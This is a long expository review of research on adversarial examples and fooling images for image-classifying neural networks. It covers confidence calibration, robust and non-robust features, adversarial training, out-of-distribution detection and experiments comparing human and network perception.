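Suppose one of ten categories scores 8 and the other nine score 0. Since e⁸ is about 2,981 and e⁰ is 1, softmax gives the first category a confidence of 2,981/2,990, or 99.7%. Scores of 108 and 100 would give the same confidence, because softmax depends only on the differences between scores. A confidence of 99.7% therefore means only that one category scored well above the others, and the image may still be a poor example of that category.

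Confidence also depends on the number of categories. If 999 other categories score 0 instead of nine, a score of 8 gives only 75% confidence. Similar categories also lower each other's confidence. If two dog breeds both score 8, neither can exceed 50%. Nguyen and colleagues offer this as one possible reason why their evolved images scored poorly in ImageNet's many dog and cat categories.

Softmax is only part of the problem. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, gave 10,000 images of pure noise to a network trained on handwritten digits. It assigned more than 50% confidence to some digit in 98.35% of them. When they replaced softmax with a separate yes-or-no output for each digit, which allowed the network to reject all ten, it still assigned more than 50% confidence to some digit in 68% of the images.

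Of the original network's false positives, 45.3% were 5s and none were 8s, whereas Borji and Lin's network labelled most of its noise as 8. The label a network gives most often to noise seems to be an accident of its design and training.

### Why confidence can grow far from the training data

Most CNNs use units called ReLUs, which output a weighted sum of their inputs if it is positive and zero otherwise. As long as no unit switches between zero and a positive output, every category's score is a linear function of the pixel values. The function a ReLU network computes is therefore made up of a large but finite number of linear pieces.

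*Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proved that if all the pixel values of almost any image are multiplied by a growing number α, the network's confidence in one category approaches 100%, even though the scaling adds no evidence to the image. Because the number of pieces is finite, the scaled image eventually stays within one of them. Each score then follows a straight line as α grows, and the category with the steepest line pulls further ahead. For example, if two categories have scores of 2α and α, the gap between them is α, so the confidence in the first is 73% at α = 1, 99.3% at α = 5 and 99.995% at α = 10.

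The theorem applies only if pixel values can grow without limit, so it can't prove that real images, whose values lie between black and white, cause this problem. Hein and colleagues tested whether images within that range can cause it by multiplying random noise until a network was 99.9% confident, then reducing any value above the permitted maximum to that maximum. Networks trained on four sets of small images were still more than 95% confident in at least 98.7% of these pictures. With the typical multiplier for the CIFAR-10 network, 8.1, about 88% of the values end up at the maximum, so the pictures would be mostly white with darker specks.

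Ordinary noise had a weaker but still large effect. The CIFAR-10 network averaged 82.5% confidence on blurred noise, compared with 94.9% on real test photographs.

A network's confidence on meaningless images depends partly on its design. Radial basis function networks, whose units respond only to inputs near stored examples, become less confident far from the training data, and Goodfellow and colleagues' version was never more than 50% confident about a noise image. But such networks generalise poorly. *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) instead gives a ReLU network an extra category whose score eventually exceeds all the others as the input moves away from the training data. This solves the problem in the theorem, but an unfamiliar photograph may not be far enough from the training data for the extra category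 to score highest.

### Small changes that add up

Linearity may also explain why a network can misclassify a photograph after an adversarial perturbation, a change computed to alter the network's answer but too small for people to notice. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that networks make these errors because they are too linear. Researchers had first suspected that networks were too irregular, with pockets of wrong answers scattered among the right ones.

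Consider a colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, with its 150,528 values, and a linear classifier whose weights are all either +0.01 or −0.01. Each value may change by 1/255 of the range from black to white, the smallest step that an ordinary image file can store. If every change has the same sign as its weight, every change raises the score, and the total rise is

150,528 × 0.01 × 1/255 ≈ 5.9.

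If the signs of the changes are random, most of their effects cancel out. The typical size of what remains depends on the square root of the number of values:

√150,528 × 0.01 × 1/255 ≈ 0.015.

The aligned changes are no larger than the random ones, but their combined effect is 388 times as large. Suppose the correct category's score is 4 points higher than its only rival's, which softmax converts to a confidence of 98%. Random changes leave the confidence at 98%. Changes aligned against the correct category put its score 1.9 points below the rival's, and the confidence falls to 13%. To typically shift the difference by the same 5.9 points, random changes would have to be about one and a half times the full range from black to white, which is impossible.

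This is why adding a little random noise to a photograph seldom changes a network's answer, while noise of the same size computed to change the answer often does. Networks can still give confident answers to pure noise because the noise doesn't have to outweigh a real object's high score and can use the full range of brightness.

Goodfellow and colleagues tested their idea by computing perturbations as if real networks were linear. A CNN trained on CIFAR-10 misclassified 87.15% of the perturbed test images, with an average confidence of 96.6% in its wrong answers. If their idea is right, training on random noise should also offer little protection, and the results were consistent with this. A network trained normally on handwritten digits misclassified 89.4% of perturbed ones. Training with two kinds of random noise resulted in error rates of 86.2% and 90.4%, while training on computed perturbations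 cut the rate to 17.9%.

Later work contradicts part of this linear account. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) traced how a network's output changes between an image and its perturbed version. The two images lay on different linear pieces, although the linear account, taken literally, predicts that they would share one. The network was also significantly less linear in the direction of the perturbation than in random directions. *Verifying the Causes of Adversarial Examples* (2020) also notes that some linear classifiers aren't vulnerable to adversarial examples.

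Many tiny changes can still add up to a large effect even if the network isn't exactly linear. This arithmetic doesn't explain why training produces weights that leave the network so vulnerable to them.

### Fragile patterns that predict the label

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) proposed that photographs contain patterns that help predict the category but that people don't notice. Tiny changes to a photograph can reverse these patterns, but training a network only for accuracy doesn't discourage it from using them.

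Ilyas and colleagues define a feature as any function f that turns an image x into a number. For two categories with labels y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if the average of y·f(x) is positive, meaning that it tends to point to the right category. It is robust if the average stays positive when someone makes the most damaging permitted change to each image. Suppose a feature's average is 0.5. If these changes lower the average to 0.4, the feature is robust. If they lower it to −0.3, the feature is useful but non-robust.

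Their key experiment tested whether non-robust features are enough to learn from. For each training photograph in CIFAR-10, they chose a wrong category, perturbed the photograph slightly so that an ordinary network assigned it to that category, and relabelled it to match. A person would see mistakes throughout the new training set, such as dogs labelled as frogs. They then trained a new network on this set and tested it on normal photographs with correct labels.

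| Training set | Accuracy on normal CIFAR-10 photographs | Accuracy on a reduced version of ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Normal photographs and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Perturbed photographs, wrong labels chosen at random | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Perturbed photographs, same wrong label for each original category | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Guessing would give 10% accuracy on CIFAR-10. The last row is the most convincing because each kind of object in those training photographs always has the same wrong label. If every dog in the training set is labeled "frog", a network that relies on what dogs look like to people will also classify dogs in normal photographs as frogs, and its accuracy will be close to zero. The new network got 43.7% right, so the perturbations must have contained information that a network can use to recognize real frogs, dogs and other objects.

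This would also explain why one perturbation often works on several networks, since networks trained on similar photographs learn similar fragile patterns. In another experiment, Ilyas and colleagues altered the training photographs to keep mainly the features used by a robust network. A network trained on these photographs in the ordinary way was fairly robust, so vulnerability depends on the data as well as the training method.

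### Are the patterns real?

Later work has supported the experiment's result. *A Discussion of Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Engstrom, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019) collected six replies from other researchers. Gabriel Goh and Preetum Nakkiran, both initially sceptical, each reproduced the mislabelled-data result. Goh also tested whether the perturbations had produced the result by adding small traces of features that people can see. This contributed slightly when the wrong labels were random, but Goh found no evidence that it mattered when each category had a fixed wrong label.

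Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, showed that some perturbations contain no such patterns. These perturbations seem to exploit quirks of a single network. They worked on the original network almost as well as standard ones, but produced the intended wrong answer in a newly trained network only 0.8% of the time, compared with 52.1% for standard perturbations. When Nakkiran repeated the mislabelled-data experiment, training on the new perturbations gave 2.5% accuracy on normal photographs, compared with 23.7% for standard ones.

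Ilyas and colleagues replied that they had never claimed fragile features were the only cause. Researchers now mostly accept that both kinds of perturbation exist, and *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls the second kind "adversarial bugs". But Nakkiran's results also suggest that the influence of fragile features varies. In the standard version with 23.7% accuracy, the network gave the wrong label suggested by the visible object 40.4% of the time, so it had learned more from the visible objects than from features people can't see.

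Eric Wallace raised a different objection in *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*. A network can also learn to classify normal photographs from another network's ordinary mistakes, without any perturbations, so the second network might just be copying the first one's behaviour. Ilyas and colleagues answered that copying useful features is what they had proposed, and that if any consistent set of answers were enough, Nakkiran's perturbations should also have worked. This seems a good reply, since Nakkiran's perturbed images got consistent answers from the original network but taught the new one almost nothing about normal photographs.

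It is less clear how different these features are from the ones people use. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) suggests that many non-robust features respond to small parts of things people recognise, such as a dog's nose or a cat's whiskers. That would fit the fooling images, where people can clearly see the stitching and buttons. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) questions whether non-robust features are useful in general, arguing that if they were as useful as natural features, networks should be able to learn good general representations from them alone.

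More recently, Gorton and Lewis (2025) argue in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* that networks are vulnerable because of superposition, which means representing more features than there are dimensions to keep them separate. For instance, two units can represent three features as directions 120 degrees apart. These directions overlap, so raising two of the features by 0.2 each lowers the apparent strength of the third by 0.2. With thousands of features, many small changes could add up to a large error. In small artificial networks, changing either superposition or robustness changed the other.

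In ResNet18, a real image network, Gorton and Lewis showed only that training for robustness reduces superposition. *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026) uses Ilyas and colleagues' theory to explain this. In this explanation, robust training makes a network drop its non-robust features, so fewer features have to share the same space. If so, the reduced superposition in ResNet18 could be a side effect of greater robustness rather than its cause. Gorton and Lewis acknowledge that there is still no consensus on the fundamental mechanism.

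### How robust are current networks?

The main defence is adversarial training, which perturbs each training image to maximise the network's error and then teaches the network the correct answer. Researchers measure the result as robust accuracy, the percentage of test images a network still classifies correctly under a standard set of attacks. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared the networks on RobustBench, the most widely used robustness leaderboard, with ordinary networks. The table shows the most robust network for each set of images.

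| Images and largest change to each value | Best ordinary network, normal images | Most robust network, normal images | Most robust network, under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 99.5% | 93.6% | 75.28% |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 | 96.08% | 75.13% | 44.78% |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | 91.0% | 78.80% | 62.12% |

These results are much better than those without a defence. With the same limit of 8/255, about 3% of the brightness range, standard perturbations made Nakkiran's ordinary CIFAR-10 network give the intended wrong answer 99.6% of the time. But even the best robust network fails on about a quarter of CIFAR-10 images after changes within that limit.

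Robust networks are also less accurate on normal images, as one would expect if they give up features that are useful but fragile. The table overstates this loss of accuracy, because some of the best ordinary networks have better designs or more training data. When Bunzel compared robust ImageNet networks with ordinary ones of the same design, the robust ones were 8.5 percentage points less accurate on average.

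Improving robust accuracy now takes a great deal of computation. According to *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026), one CIFAR-10 network reached 74% robust accuracy after training on 300 million generated images, which took more than 10²¹ arithmetic operations. The trend suggests a ceiling of about 90%, and reaching it would take around 10³⁰ operations, roughly a billion times as many. Better methods could reduce the computation needed, but recent gains have been small. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (2026) used the internal activity of an image generator to guide training, and raised a smaller network's robust accuracy from 67.31% to 67.86%.

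Robustness to small changes doesn't make a network classify images as people do. In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) tested 17 robust networks on images designed to make other robust networks disagree. The networks agreed with individual people 67.3% of the time, while people agreed with each other 81.3% of the time.

### Can networks reject unfamiliar images?

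A network doesn't need to classify a meaningless image correctly if a detection method can identify the image as unlike the network's training data. Researchers call such images out-of-distribution. The method gives every image a familiarity score, which can be the network's confidence, and rejects images that score too low.

Two common measures are AUROC and FPR95. AUROC is the probability that a random familiar image scores higher than a random unfamiliar one, so guessing gives 50%. Like d′, it doesn't depend on the criterion. FPR95 is the percentage of unfamiliar images accepted as familiar when the criterion is low enough to accept 95% of familiar ones. Researchers also distinguish "near" unfamiliar images, such as photographs of objects outside the network's categories, from "far" ones, such as textures or handwritten digits.

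*Mind the Way You Select Negative Texts* (2026) reports results for a method based on vision-language models, which compares images with text for unfamiliar things as well as for the known categories:

| Familiar images | Unfamiliar images | AUROC | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | Textures (far) | 96.74% | 18.17% |
| ImageNet | NINCO, photographs of other objects (near) | 84.16% | 60.90% |
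| CIFAR-10 | Handwritten digits (far) | 100.00% | 0.00% |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 (near) | 91.81% | 37.26% |

Telling handwritten digits from small colour photographs is now trivial, but about 61% of the unfamiliar objects in NINCO are still mistaken for familiar ones. Detection has improved for images similar to the training data. In 2018, screening by confidence with Hein and colleagues' ordinary CIFAR-10 network missed 71.5% of CIFAR-100 images, compared with 37.26% here. Some of that improvement probably comes from the much larger and more varied training sets of vision-language models, which may well include the supposedly unfamiliar objects.

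A method's average score across tests can hide weaknesses. *Exploiting Local Flatness for Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) notes that several detection methods are strongly biased towards particular datasets or overfit to particular visual statistics. For example, a method that recognises textures by their fine detail may not help much with an unfamiliar animal.

Good results on random noise can also be misleading. Hein and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network to spread its confidence evenly over all ten categories when given noise. Its average confidence on new noise fell to 10%, the lowest possible, and its AUROC for separating noise from photographs was 100%. They then searched near each noise image for the one that the network classified most confidently. The average confidence rose to 98.5% and the AUROC fell to 3.2%, so the network was usually more confident about this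 noise than about photographs.

When the training included the same kind of search, the network's average confidence on noise chosen to fool it fell to 11.2%. But neither kind of training made the network less confident about CIFAR-100 photographs, which showed unfamiliar objects. Its average confidence on those stayed at about 76%.

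## Do people respond to the patterns that fool networks?

People respond to some of the patterns that fool networks, but usually much more weakly. When they have to choose between two labels for a fooling image, they pick the network's label about three times in four, but if the alternative is well chosen, they pick it little more often than chance. Small perturbations that reverse a network's answer shift people's choices by only a few percentage points. However, perturbations computed with adversarially trained networks can make most people report a different animal.

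### Guessing the network's answer

In *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, Zhou and Firestone (2019) told online participants about a machine that names pictures and sometimes gives surprising answers. Participants looked at images that had fooled a network and guessed what the network had called them. Four of the eight experiments used 48 of the patterned images that Nguyen and colleagues had evolved to fool AlexNet.

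In the simplest version, people saw one image with two labels, AlexNet's own and one drawn at random from the other 47 images. They chose AlexNet's label 74% of the time. They could have done this by matching colours, for instance by choosing "bagel" over "pinwheel" for a round golden blob, so Zhou and Firestone replaced the random label with AlexNet's second choice, which for the blob was "pretzel". Most people still favoured the first choice. People also beat chance when all 48 labels were available, and when asked simply "What is this?"

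The other experiments used coloured static, handwritten digits with some altered pixels, photographs with a patch of noise in one corner, and computer-generated objects with misleading textures. In every experiment, more than 80% of participants matched the network more often than chance.

### The same answers, counted differently

Beating chance can be a low bar. Someone who guesses at random among 48 labels for 48 images will match AlexNet once on average. Zhou and Firestone's count therefore treats a person who matches two images the same as one who matches all 48. Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, calculated that about 45% of blindfolded participants would count as agreeing with the network. They went back to the original data and worked out the average agreement instead:

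| Images | Labels or images to choose from | People who beat chance | Average agreement | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patterned, random alternative | 2 | 98% | 74.2% | 50% |
| Patterned, AlexNet's second choice | 2 | 91% | 61.6% | 50% |
| Patterned, guess the machine's label | 48 | 88% | 10.1% | 2.1% |
| Patterned, "What is this?" | 48 | 90% | 10.0% | 2.1% |
| Coloured static | 8 | 81% | 29.0% | 12.5% |
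| Altered digits | 9 | 89% | 16.0% | 11.1% |
| Photographs with a noise patch | 2 | 87% | 73.5% | 50% |
| Objects with misleading textures | 2 | 83% | 59.6% | 50% |

None of the 335 people who chose from 48 labels agreed with AlexNet on as many as half of the images. For 21 of the images, agreement was at or below chance. A few images accounted for much of the remaining agreement, including one that AlexNet labelled "chainlink fence" and that looks like a chainlink fence. On average, people chose eight or nine other labels more often than AlexNet's.

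But 10% agreement with 48 labels and 74% with two seem to reflect about the same modest sensitivity. If each label gives a person some amount of internal evidence, AlexNet's label gives more on average, and the person picks whichever label gives the most, signal detection theory implies a d′ of about 0.8 for 10% with 48 labels and about 0.9 for 74% with two. The calculation assumes that the wrong labels are all equally unsuitable, which is only roughly true.

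A second network, GoogLeNet, agreed with AlexNet more often than people did. GoogLeNet gave about a fifth of Nguyen and colleagues' images the same label as AlexNet, out of 1,000 possible labels. People matched AlexNet on a tenth, even though they had only 48 labels to choose from. The two networks still disagreed on most of the images.

### Changing the alternatives and the images

Dujmović and colleagues then ran five experiments with 200 people in each. In the first, people chose from four labels for each of ten patterned images. When the other three labels were random, people chose AlexNet's label 49.8% of the time. When the other labels were for objects that shared visible features with the image, they chose it 28.5% of the time, compared with 25% expected by chance.

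One of these images contains a fluorescent orange curve, and AlexNet labels it "volcano" with over 99% confidence. The matched alternatives were "lighter", "missile" and "table lamp", which are also AlexNet categories. People can apparently use the curve to rule out most objects, but not to work out which glowing object it is. Comparing them with AlexNet here is a little unfair to people, because Nguyen and colleagues' program kept only images that AlexNet labelled confidently. The fall from 49.8% to 28.5% doesn't depend on that comparison, and it is good evidence that people were using general features such as colour and curvature.

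Agreement also depended on which image represented a category. Nguyen and colleagues had evolved five images for each category, and Dujmović and colleagues asked a separate group which of the five looked most and least like the object it was meant to show. New participants chose AlexNet's label far more often than chance for the best images, and less often than chance for the worst. AlexNet labelled both with over 99% confidence. So the fact that people could match the best "penguin" image to its label doesn't mean that AlexNet represents penguins as people do.

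For some images, people showed almost no agreement with the networks. They performed at or close to chance on images that Nguyen and colleagues had evolved to fool a digit classifier. Dujmović and colleagues also computed new images of static that fooled AlexNet or ResNet-18, and people did not beat chance on any of them. In the final experiment, at least nine out of ten networks gave each image the same label. People chose that label slightly less often than chance when the alternatives also fitted the image.

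Zhou and Firestone had already doubted that people could decipher a perturbation spread thinly over every pixel, and suggested that the limits of the human eye might be why. Dujmović and colleagues reply that the same program produced both the images people could decipher and the ones they could not. Networks also make mistakes after changes that people see easily, such as a new colour or an unusual pose.

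### Looking like something and looking to be it

Zhou and Firestone think it unlikely that their participants truly recognised most of the images. They point out that people distinguish between looking like a thing and looking to be that thing. A cloud, for example, can look like a dog without anyone taking it for one. A classifier cannot express this difference because it has to pick the best label on its list, and the participants in the experiments had to do the same.

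This makes deciphering a fooling image more like pareidolia than like an ordinary mistake. But people usually notice a face in a socket without any suggestions, whereas the "What is this?" experiment still offered 48 labels. Asking people to describe the images freely would better test what they see. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) raises the further question of whether people would use such features to categorise things even if they could recognise them. Zhou and Firestone's results can't answer this because the patterned and static images contain no real object to compete with the pattern, and when an image did show a real digit or object, participants had to guess the network's mistake rather than name what they saw.

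### Perturbed photographs at a glance

A perturbed photograph still shows a real object, which people usually name correctly given enough time. In *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (2018), Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues therefore showed each photograph for only about 63 to 71 milliseconds, followed by a rapid series of random patterns that interrupted further processing. The 38 participants had to choose between two categories, such as cat and dog.

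To make the perturbations more likely to work on people, the researchers computed each one against ten networks at once, reasoning that a pattern that fools many networks is more likely to fool another observer. They also blurred the networks' input to imitate the eye, which sees less detail away from the centre of gaze. Each pixel value could change by up to 32 on a scale of 0 to 255, so people could notice the perturbation, but it didn't change what the photograph showed.

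A perturbation might cause errors just by making the photograph harder to see. As a control, Elsayed and colleagues turned the same perturbation upside down before adding it to the photograph. Some participants did the task with more than one pair of categories, which gave 91 comparisons. In 61 of them, the person was less accurate with the original perturbation than with the upside-down one.

*Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023) gives the size of the effect for what appear to be the same data. The original perturbations raised people's error rate by 4 to 9 percentage points (95% confidence interval) compared with the upside-down ones. The accuracy of a ResNet that was not used to compute the perturbations fell from 85–93% to 9–13%, depending on the categories, so the effect on this network was roughly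 ten times as large as the effect on people.

Some of the human effect may come from the perturbation covering useful parts of the animal, which an upside-down copy would cover less precisely. Without a time limit, people still misidentified 13.5% of cats and dogs with the original perturbation and 8.9% with the upside-down control. But this covering can't explain another of Elsayed and colleagues' results. They perturbed photographs of unrelated objects, such as an aeroplane, towards "cat" or "dog" and asked people which of the two they saw. Both answers were wrong, but people chose the one the perturbation favoured more often than chance.

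### Which omelette looks more like a cat?

Veerabadran and colleagues found an effect even with much smaller changes and unlimited viewing time. They showed people two versions of the same photograph side by side, each perturbed towards a different category. For example, people might see two nearly identical pictures of an omelette and have to choose which looked more like a cat. Both versions show the same object, which gives no reason to choose one over the other, so even a slight influence of the perturbation can show up over many trials.

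The smallest perturbation changed each pixel value by at most 2 out of 255. People chose the version perturbed towards the named category 52% of the time, and a network that had not been used to compute the perturbations chose it 85.3% of the time. If choices are random when the perturbation has no influence, the perturbation determined about 4% of people's choices and 71% of the network's. Larger perturbations, of up to 16 out of 255, affected people more. Averaged over all sizes, people in this experiment chose the version perturbed towards the named category at a rate 5 to 7 percentage points above chance.

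People's choices changed with the category named in the question, so a general preference for the sharper or less distorted version can't explain them. However, the network's responses only weakly predicted people's choices on individual images, with correlations between 0.13 and 0.29 across three experiments of this kind.

Veerabadran and colleagues conclude that people and networks both pick up subtle statistical patterns of natural images. Tests on ordinary photographs would miss this shared sensitivity, because the object in the picture determines nearly every answer. The researchers don't think the networks' resemblance to the brain explains the effect, since self-attention networks also produced it. These networks compare all parts of an image with one another, instead of passing small local filters over it as a CNN does.

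When people chose between perturbations from the two designs, they picked the self-attention network's version as more like the target about 60% to 63% of the time. Its perturbations tended to follow the edges of objects, and people's preferences correlated weakly with the strength of these edges (0.16). This is some evidence that a perturbation affects people more when it alters shapes, but the networks also differed in other ways.

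### Perturbations from robust networks

The effect on people is far larger when the perturbation comes from an adversarially trained network. *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts* (Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo, 2023) compared perturbations of animal photographs made with four versions of ResNet50 that differed only in how much adversarial training they had received. Online participants saw each picture for 200 milliseconds and chose one of nine animal categories.

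Gaziv and colleagues measured the size of a perturbation by squaring the change to each pixel value, adding the squares and taking the square root, with pixel values running from 0 to 1. Two natural photographs are typically about 130 apart on this scale. Random changes of up to about 30 hardly affect people's recognition.

At a size of 30, perturbations from the ordinary network still had little effect on people. Those from a network trained to resist changes of up to 3 led people to choose a category other than the original about 90% of the time. When Gaziv and colleagues perturbed a photograph towards a particular animal, people chose that animal 60% of the time, compared with about 11% expected from guessing. As a control, the researchers blended in part of a real photograph of the target animal, limited to the same total size, which had no noticeable effect.

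These perturbations are small compared with the distance between photographs, but a size of 30 spread evenly over the picture's 150,528 values still changes each by about 8% of the range from black to white. Gaziv and colleagues note that studies of adversarial attacks typically use sizes of 3 or less, or at most about 0.8% per value. To be disrupted as much as a second robust network, people needed a perturbation roughly twice as large.

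Exposures from 100 to 800 milliseconds made little difference, so brief viewing doesn't seem to explain the result. The list of nine animals might matter more. A participant who saw a dog with a few frog-like features would have to call it a dog or a frog, and could not report a mixture. When Gaziv and colleagues also started from random noise, people chose the intended animal 70% of the time, although the pictures of some animals were often unconvincing. The noise contains no other animal, so people may choose the intended one even when the likeness is poor.

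Whether people are making an error here is debatable, because the perturbation may have added enough of a frog to the photograph to make "frog" a reasonable answer. Elsayed and colleagues tried to avoid this problem by keeping their perturbations small enough that people with unlimited time would generally still see the original object. Whether or not these answers are errors, the results show that a robust network can find efficient ways to change what people report, while an ordinary network with the same design cannot.

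*Noninvasive precision modulation of high-level neural population activity via natural vision perturbations*, a 2025 follow-up, extends the approach from people's reports to the activity of groups of neurons.

### Why people can interpret these perturbations

The distinction between robust and non-robust features explains much of the difference between networks and people. Suppose that dogs and frogs differ in two features that a network could use. The non-robust feature is a faint texture, which a change of size 1 can reverse, and the robust feature is the shape of the head, which takes a change of size 20. An ordinary network can use both, so the smallest change that turns its answer from "dog" to "frog" is one that reverses the texture, and people who look at the changed image don't see a frog.

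Adversarial training with a limit of 3 reverses the texture in the training photographs whenever that would cause an error. The texture then no longer reliably predicts the label, so the network learns to rely on the head. A later perturbation has to alter the shape of the head to change the network's answer, and people notice that too. Training with a limit of 1 would remove fewer of the fragile patterns, which fits Gaziv and colleagues' finding that perturbations from such a network affected people less than those from one trained with a limit of 3.

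Srinivas and Bordt (2023), in *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?*, explain the same effect geometrically. Realistic images make up a thin surface, or manifold, within the space of all possible images. A random change to a photograph nearly always moves it off this surface and covers it in specks, while a change along the surface produces another realistic image. They propose that people can interpret a network's gradients if the network is less sensitive to changes that lead off the surface than to changes along it.

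For example, suppose a network's "frog" score rises by 1 for each unit of change along the surface and by 0.1 for each unit off it. The gradient has the same proportions, so about 99% of its squared length lies along the surface, and following it mostly makes the picture more like a realistic frog. For an ordinary network, the proportions could easily be reversed, and following the gradient would mostly add specks.

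Too much robustness can also be a problem, because a network that ignores large changes may ignore useful ones. Srinivas and Bordt identify a range of excessive robustness that affects both accuracy and how well the gradients match human perception. In Gaziv and colleagues' experiment, perturbations from networks trained with a limit of 10 disrupted people's answers less, for their size, than those from networks trained with a limit of 3.

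### Images that a network cannot tell apart

An adversarial perturbation reveals a change that matters to the network and hardly matters to people. Model metamers reveal the opposite, which is a change that matters to people but not to the network. A model metamer is an image that produces nearly the same activity in a chosen layer as a natural image does, although the two images differ. If a(x) is the layer's activity for an image x, and x₀ is the natural image, the usual method starts from noise and adjusts the pixels to minimise

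|a(x) − a(x₀)|².

The term "metamer" comes from research on colour. The human eye has three types of colour sensor, so two lights with different mixtures of wavelengths look identical if each type of sensor responds the same way to both. A simpler example is a unit that adds the values of two pixels. It gives the same response of 4 to the images (3, 1), (1, 3) and (2, 2), so the three images are metamers for that unit.

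Any system that discards information has metamers, which are different inputs that it represents in the same way. ResNet50 reduces the 150,528 values of a colour photograph to 2,048 just before its output layer, so there are at least 148,480 independent ways to change the photograph slightly while leaving those 2,048 values essentially the same. Discarding information is useful when it lets the network ignore lighting or the position of a dog, but the network may not ignore the same differences that people do.

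In *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) tested people on metamers, which are images that produce almost the same activity in a network as a recognisable photograph. People frequently could not recognise metamers made from the networks' later layers. Other networks also tended to struggle with the metamers that people could not recognise. This suggests that a network ignores many differences that other networks detect, and that it does not need to ignore them to do its task.

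A network may correctly label every photograph of a dog in a test set and still have this problem, because the set doesn't include the strange images that the network would treat as equivalent to those dogs. Metamers also differ from fooling images, because a metamer matches a real image in the activity of a whole layer, not just in the final label. A fooling image can get the label "dog" with activity quite unlike that for any real dog.

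### Looking for human metamers directly

Experiments with model metamers only test people on images that a network already treats as equivalent, so they don't reveal which images are equivalent for people. *MAME* (Kamao, Ono and colleagues, 2025) introduces an adaptive method for finding those images. A network provides the directions in which to change an image, and the method uses people's answers to determine how much the image can change before they notice.

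Kamao and colleagues used an adversarially trained ResNet50 because Feather and colleagues had found that its metamers were closest to human ones. They measured which filters tended to respond together in an early, a middle and a late layer. They extracted three main patterns of variation for each layer from 1,000 photographs. They could then strengthen or weaken one pattern at a time in a new photograph.

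Each trial had three steps:

1. The participant saw the original and the altered image, one after the other in random order.
2. A third image appeared, identical to one of the first two, and the participant said which.
3. The program reduced the alteration after two correct answers in a row and increased it after one error, then generated the next image.

This rule settles where people are right about 71% of the time, which estimates the boundary between images they can and can't tell apart. Eight people completed 1,350 trials each. The images appeared 4, 8 or 12 degrees from the centre of gaze, and an eye tracker checked that participants weren't looking directly at them.

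People were least sensitive to changes based on the early layer. By four measures, the altered images at the boundary differed more from the originals for this layer than for the later ones. Any such alteration changes the network's activity, so the early layer must respond to many differences that people miss. This is surprising because the first stages of the brain's visual system inspired the early layers of CNNs. Kamao and colleagues suggest that ResNet50's first filters may partly explain the result, because they lack the broad wave patterns that people are sensitive to.

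The method measures whether two images look the same in peripheral vision, so it doesn't directly test recognition. The results come from only eight people and one network. They don't contradict Feather and colleagues' findings about late layers, since one layer of a network can register differences that people miss while another discards differences that people see.

### Making two networks disagree

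Perturbations and metamers test one network at a time. Controversial stimuli are images that two networks classify differently, so people's answers can show which network better matches human perception. Golan, Raju and Kriegeskorte introduced the method in *Controversial stimuli* (2020).

Ordinary photographs are inefficient for this purpose. If two networks each label 95% of photographs correctly, they must both be right on at least 90%, so at most 10% of the photographs can distinguish them. A search can instead look for an image x that makes the smaller of two confidences as large as possible:

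min(p_A(cat | x), p_B(dog | x)).

Here p_A is the first network's confidence in "cat" and p_B is the second's in "dog". Confidences of 99% and 20% give a score of 20%, while 80% and 80% give 80%, so the search favours images on which both networks are confident. If people see a cat, the first network predicts their judgements better, and if they see neither animal, both networks are wrong. This method does not need the assumption, usual in studies of adversarial examples, that a perturbed photograph still belongs to its original category.

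Golan and colleagues used handwritten digits and small colour photographs. Networks that had learned what the images tend to look like predicted people's judgements better than networks that had learned only to assign labels, but none predicted them fully. Reznik and colleagues used the same principle in their 2026 comparison of robust networks.

Controversial stimuli are images on which two networks disagree, so they can't reveal an error that both networks share. Dujmović and colleagues' final experiment suggests that this limitation matters in practice, because nine out of ten networks gave its images the same label but people preferred other labels.

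## What do people recognise in degraded images that networks miss?

People can recognise a pan from a broken outline, a cat from its silhouette and a bicycle through visual noise. Most vision networks do much worse on such images, even when they match people on ordinary photographs. These images mainly preserve the arrangement of an object's parts, and networks trained only to sort photographs into categories make little use of it. Some newer networks come much closer to human performance, especially those trained on captions, unlabelled photographs or billions of images.

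These failures are misses, but they can share a cause with false positives. A network that ignores how parts are arranged can miss an object whose texture is gone, and can also classify any image containing red stitching as a baseball.

### From noise to texture

*Comparing deep neural networks against humans* (Geirhos, Janssen and colleagues, 2017) tested people and three networks on the same photographs. People saw each photograph for 200 milliseconds, then a flash of patterned noise, and clicked one of 16 categories. One experiment, with five participants, changed every pixel's brightness by a random amount.

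| | Correct without noise | Correct with mild noise |
|---|---|---|
| People | 80.5% | 75.1% |
| VGG-16 | 89.9% | 44.0% |
| GoogLeNet | 81.7% | 34.0% |
| AlexNet | 70.0% | 19.3% |

VGG-16 was more accurate than people on the clean photographs, but mild noise more than halved its accuracy and lowered people's by only about 5 percentage points. With stronger noise, AlexNet and GoogLeNet classified almost every image as a bottle, much as digit classifiers tend to assign pure noise to one particular digit.

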